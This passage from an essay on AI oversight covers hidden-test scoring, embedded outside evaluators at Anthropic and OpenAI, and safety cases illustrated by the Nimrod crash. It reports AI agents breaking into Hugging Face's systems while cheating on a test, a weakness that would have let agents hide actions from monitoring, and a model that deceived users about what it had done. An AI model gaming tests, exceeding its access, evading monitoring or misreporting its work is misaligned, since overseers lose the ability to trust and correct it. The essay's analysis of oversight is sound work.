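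The method needs a lot of data. In a set of 100 tasks, each task moves the score by one percentage point, so noise large enough to hide the result of a single task would also hide most real improvements.

Both methods limit how much a team can gain by selecting lucky results, but the scores still depend on the grader. If the shop's grader checks only closing messages, the agent will score about 91% on both the tuning tasks and the hidden ones, and the program won't detect a problem. Testing agents can also leak the hidden tasks in a way that Kaggle's organisers don't face. When an outsider tests a company's model through the company's own servers, the company receives the text of every hidden task, and the outsider has to trust the company not to keep it.

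### What an outside evaluator needs

Someone outside the company can keep the hidden tasks, choose the grader and run the test. How much this helps depends on what the evaluator can see, who pays, who chooses the question and who decides what to publish.

Publication matters because a company can hire several evaluators and publish only the report it likes best. Suppose a weak refund agent has a 30% chance of passing any one evaluator's test. If the company hires three evaluators, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. The public would then see a misleading result even if every evaluator were honest and competent.

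Access for outside evaluators became a prominent issue after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier. Other risks depend on how the company monitors its models, which testing the model alone doesn't cover. Apollo Research does external testing for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July incident did happen before any release.

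On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR that level of access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

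The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on news reports from Clubic (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and on Apollo Research's own account, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
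|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for a few areas such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only; if others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
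| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can demand cuts in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR can object in public | Apollo will publish reports and can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, since an assessor who could talk only to approved employees would not have the access an ordinary employee has.

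Conversations with staff matter because documents mostly cover what an evaluator already thought to ask about. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the team tried three other graders, the evaluator knows to ask for those scores. But staff have to feel safe mentioning such things. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

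Earlier in 2026, independent reviewers from METR and Redwood Research used deeper access to examine OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so the public had only OpenAI's word for them.

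### Who pays and who asks

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with it. The article adds that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but its staff will know that a harsh report could cost their employer far more than the evaluation fee, and readers can't measure how much that influences them. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

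Even an unpaid evaluator with full access can end up checking the wrong thing if the company decides what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This guards well against vagueness, because the company has to commit to something that could turn out to be false. But the company can still omit claims that would fail. The refund shop could invite an evaluator to check that its agent never refunds more than the purchase price and say nothing about gift cards. The evaluator therefore needs the right to add claims, or at least to publish a list of what the company didn't let it test.

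The four assessors at OpenAI are working on different questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception work. This review is closest to the refund shop asking someone to check its grader. Goodfire will help debug models during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That is more like consultancy than an audit, though it may make the models safer.

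Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The pledges are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to drop an audit after a bad year, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor may still find a lenient one.

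### Safety cases and the Nimrod

An audit needs an explanation of why a system's test scores show that it is safe, as well as the scores themselves. Many industries provide this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The refund shop could write one for its €200 limit on refunds without staff approval. The shop would argue that the agent can't change the payment system that enforces the limit, and support each step with tests and a list of the agent's permissions.

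Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, called a reliability case, which also lists the system changes that require new tests.

A safety case can also become a way to justify what people already believe. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had missed the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had taken nearly four years to write and had cost over £400,000, according to the passage quoted in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that writing the case became a "tick-box" exercise.

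The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the same arithmetic as for trials without a failure, even 30 years without such a fire would show with 95% confidence only that the fleet has one less than about once in ten years. That assumes the aircraft and the way crews used them did not change over the period.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An engineer who wants to prove that the shop's €200 refund limit works will request refunds of €201, €500 and €1,000 and watch the system block all three. Someone trying to defeat the limit will request three refunds of €200 on the same order, and is likely to find out that the agent can send a customer €600, which the first engineer would probably miss.

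Separating the two roles also takes time. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

Defenders of safety cases can point to Haddon-Cave's conclusion that preparing the Nimrod case with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. On this view, the method was sound, but the people using it had already made up their minds. Lord Cullen, who led a British rail accident inquiry, said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A written argument also lets critics challenge the reasoning behind a safety claim. A safety case for OpenAI's o3 would have had to include the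 reasoning that Stein-Perlman found missing.

However, a method that works only when people use it with an open mind offers limited protection against people who don't. The defenders also don't have much evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe safety cases as an accepted way to show that an organisation manages risk in a disciplined way, but cite research, including Leveson's, that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators.

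In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training as well as release, so that a frontier training run would continue only if a safety case supported it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether this would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

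Under the proposal, when the evidence is unclear, training stops until a safety case shows that it's safe enough, rather than continuing until somebody shows that it's dangerous. OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes act on an unwelcome result. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, the same fault that left Mara waiting for her €40.

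But cancelling one release while an earlier model is on sale costs less than abandoning a large training run halfway through. The reviewers are also close to the company. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A team with an idle data centre has at least as much reason to believe its model is "safe anyway" as the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had to believe the aircraft was. OpenAI could counter this by writing down, before each run, which findings would keep the run stopped, and paying a separate team to look for them.
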